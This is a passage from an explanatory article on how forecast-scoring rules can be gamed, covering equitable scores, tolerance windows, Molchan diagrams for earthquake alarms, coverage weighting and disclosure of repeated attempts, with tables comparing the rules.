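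Passing that test doesn't change the incentive beforehand, so a forecaster who sees a 30% chance of frost still does best by saying "frost". Any yes-or-no forecast from an uncertain forecaster is a hedge in the older sense, so Taggart and Loveday prefer to avoid the word and describe which forecasts a score rewards. Even for relabelling, equitability guarantees only that random forecasters can't gain, and Hogan and colleagues note that forecasters with some skill may still gain.

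For probability forecasts, Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that a broad class of smooth scores can't be both proper and equitable. Taggart and Loveday found scores that are both, by allowing the score to jump suddenly. If frost occurs on 10% of days, one such score gives a penalty of 0.1 when the forecast was above 10% and no frost came, and 0.9 when the forecast was 10% or lower and frost did come. Every constant forecast then has an expected penalty of 0.09. But a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% can report 11% or 99% and expect the same penalty, so exaggerating makes no difference to the expected score.

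### Choosing the window and showing the alternatives

If evaluators fix the window before they see the results, they can't try several windows and publish the most flattering result. The width should come from evidence that does not depend on the forecasts, such as repeated measurements, or from a decision that someone has to make. The solar-wind researchers, for example, based their three-hour window on the timing errors in the event catalogues. For earthquake alarms, evaluators need to fix more than the window's width. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) points out that the trade-off between hits and false alarms is hard to measure unless researchers specify the forecast period, the alarm period or an independent test period.

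Forecasters can still tailor their forecasts to a fixed window. CDC announced its influenza window in advance, which made it possible to compute the best over-sharp report. A real user need can also justify a window so wide that almost any forecast falls within it.

Showing results for several windows makes a flattering choice visible. Take the rainfall example again, in which 60% of days are dry and an informed forecaster predicts 0 mm before dry days and 5 mm before wet ones. The hit rates are:

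| Window | 1 mm every day | Informed forecaster | Best constant for that window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ±0.5 mm | 6.6% | 62.9% | 67.3% |
| ±1 mm | 73.2% | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| ±2 mm | 78.0% | 72.1% | 82.0% |
| ±4 mm | 85.3% | 86.1% | 91.9% |
| ±8 mm | 93.4% | 97.0% | 98.4% |

Comparing the rows shows that the hit rate of "1 mm every day" depends heavily on the tolerance window being just wide enough to include dry days. Someone who saw only the ±1 mm row might conclude that this forecast is the better one.

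For single-number forecasts, the area under a graph of miss rate against window half-width is the mean absolute error. A forecast that is 3 mm off misses with every window narrower than ±3 mm and hits with every wider one, so the area for that forecast alone is 3 mm, its absolute error. The mean absolute error is lower for the informed forecaster than for "1 mm every day".

The last column shows why the best constant can be a misleading reference. The best constant beats the informed forecaster at every width, but only because the constant changes from row to row. No single constant could do this, so evaluators who publish results for a range of windows should also score each constant forecast across the whole range.

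For probability forecasts, the range of windows should include zero. At zero, FluSight's multibin score becomes the ordinary logarithmic score, which exposes reports that are too sharp. But a range of windows doesn't produce a ranking when the curves cross, as they do here.

### Charging for the space and time that alarms cover

Seismologists have a way of making forecasters pay for generous alarms. A *Molchan diagram* plots the share of earthquakes that the alarms missed against the share of space and time that the alarms covered. With no alarms, coverage is 0% and the miss rate is 100%. With a permanent alarm everywhere, it is the other way round. Random alarms lie on the diagonal between these two points, where the miss rate and the coverage add up to 1. A simple measure of skill is the distance below that line:

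1 − miss rate − coverage

Widening the tolerance does not automatically raise measured skill if evaluators count the tolerance as part of the alarm coverage. Suppose a program issues 100 alarms at random times in a year. With a tolerance of three hours either way, the alarms cover 6.6% of the year and catch about 6.6% of events. With 12 hours either way, they cover 24% and catch about 24%. The expected skill is zero in both cases, as it is for a constant alarm.

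Molchan (2008), in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, proved that the diagonal represents random guessing only if coverage weights each region by its long-run rate of earthquakes. Many studies weight regions by area instead. Suppose two districts are the same size, but 90% of earthquakes strike in one of them. A permanent alarm in that district covers 50% of the area and misses 10% of the earthquakes, for an apparent skill of 0.4. Weighted by earthquake rate, the same alarm has a coverage of 90% and a skill of zero.

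When coverage is measured by area, an alarm map can score well just by marking where earthquakes usually happen. Mohammadigheymasi, Mousavi and Pombo (2026), in *ANADEF*, measured coverage this way for the Zagros mountains in Iran, scoring maps against 55 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more between 2015 and 2024. On a scale where random alarms score 0 and perfect ones 1, a fixed map of past earthquake activity scored 0.61. Adding a measure of stress in the rock, based on the proportion of small to large earthquakes, raised this to 0.69. The combined map caught about as many earthquakes as the map of past activity while covering 28% of the area instead of 34%. The researchers rightly used the map of past activity as the benchmark, because only the improvement over it can count as evidence for the stress measure.

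Weighting by earthquake rate has a drawback similar to SEEPS's. Molchan showed that the best strategy under this weighting is to raise an alarm where the current risk is highest *relative to the usual risk*. If the weekly chance of an earthquake rises from 0.1% to 0.3% in a quiet region and from 2% to 2.5% in an active one, the quiet region gets the alarm first, although an earthquake is over eight times as likely in the active one. This is reasonable for testing whether a method adds information, but for protecting people, Molchan suggests weighting regions by something like population.

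Evaluators should subtract coverage from the hit rate rather than divide the hit rate by it. In the Zagros study, an alarm over about 8 of 18,000 map cells caught one of 15 larger earthquakes. Dividing gave a "gain" of 152, while subtracting gave only about 0.07. Mohammadigheymasi and colleagues rejected the ratio for this reason.

Allowing each alarm to match only one event also prevents inflation. Suppose one alarm comes before a swarm of six earthquakes and the forecaster misses four others. Counting every earthquake gives a hit rate of 60% for one successful alarm, while one-to-one matching gives 10%. The 10% figure is arguably too harsh, since the alarm covered the whole swarm. Counting the swarm as one event gives 20%, but evaluators need to define a swarm in advance.

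Chance also strongly affects results when there are few events. *A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data* (2019) describes a binomial test by Zechar and Jordan. Random alarms that cover 30% of the rate-weighted space and time have a 15% chance of catching at least five of ten earthquakes and a 5% chance of catching at least six. The test treats earthquakes as independent, but nine of the 55 in the Zagros study were aftershocks of others.

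When earthquakes cluster like this, Luen and Stark's simple rule, which predicts another earthquake after each large one, is a harder reference to beat than random alarms. Stark also proposed a version in which a biased coin toss determines whether to raise each alarm.

### Counting the attempts

None of these rules accounts for luck. If 41 useless methods each have an independent 5% chance of passing a significance test, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes. A reader who sees only the best result will take it for a discovery, unless they know that 41 methods were tried and can discount it or ask for a test on new data.

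Every setting that researchers tried counts as an attempt, as does every complete method. Mohammadigheymasi and colleagues searched many combinations of alarm thresholds and kept the one that scored best on the same 55 earthquakes used to report the result. They call the result in-sample, and they accounted for the search by repeating it on 1,000 randomised versions of the stress map. The real map did better than chance when they shuffled the map cell by cell (p = 0.012), but it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold when they preserved the map's spatial patterns (p = 0.057). The second test is more convincing because real stress maps are not random from one cell to the next.

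They have also frozen the thresholds and published an alarm map for 2025 to 2029. Its results will be better evidence than any correction for past searching. Disclosure is limited because it relies on researchers keeping an honest count, and no group can count the failures that others never published.

### The rules and the exploits

"Partly" in the table means that a rule reduces the gain from an exploit or makes it easier to notice, but doesn't remove it. The table includes equitable scores as an alternative to choosing the best constant forecast.

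| Rule | Mismatched baseline | Best constant | Over-sharp report | Over-wide report | Random alarms | Window chosen after the fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proper score decides the ranking | No | Yes | Yes, unless only the winner counts | Yes, unless only the winner counts | Yes, if forecasters give probabilities | Yes, for the ranking |
| Same window, with the best constant as reference | Yes, if the reference fits the local climate | Yes | No | No | No | No |
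| Equitable score | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes, on average | No |
| Window fixed beforehand | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Results for a range of windows | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Charge for coverage, one event per alarm | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes, on average | Partly |
| Number of attempts disclosed | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
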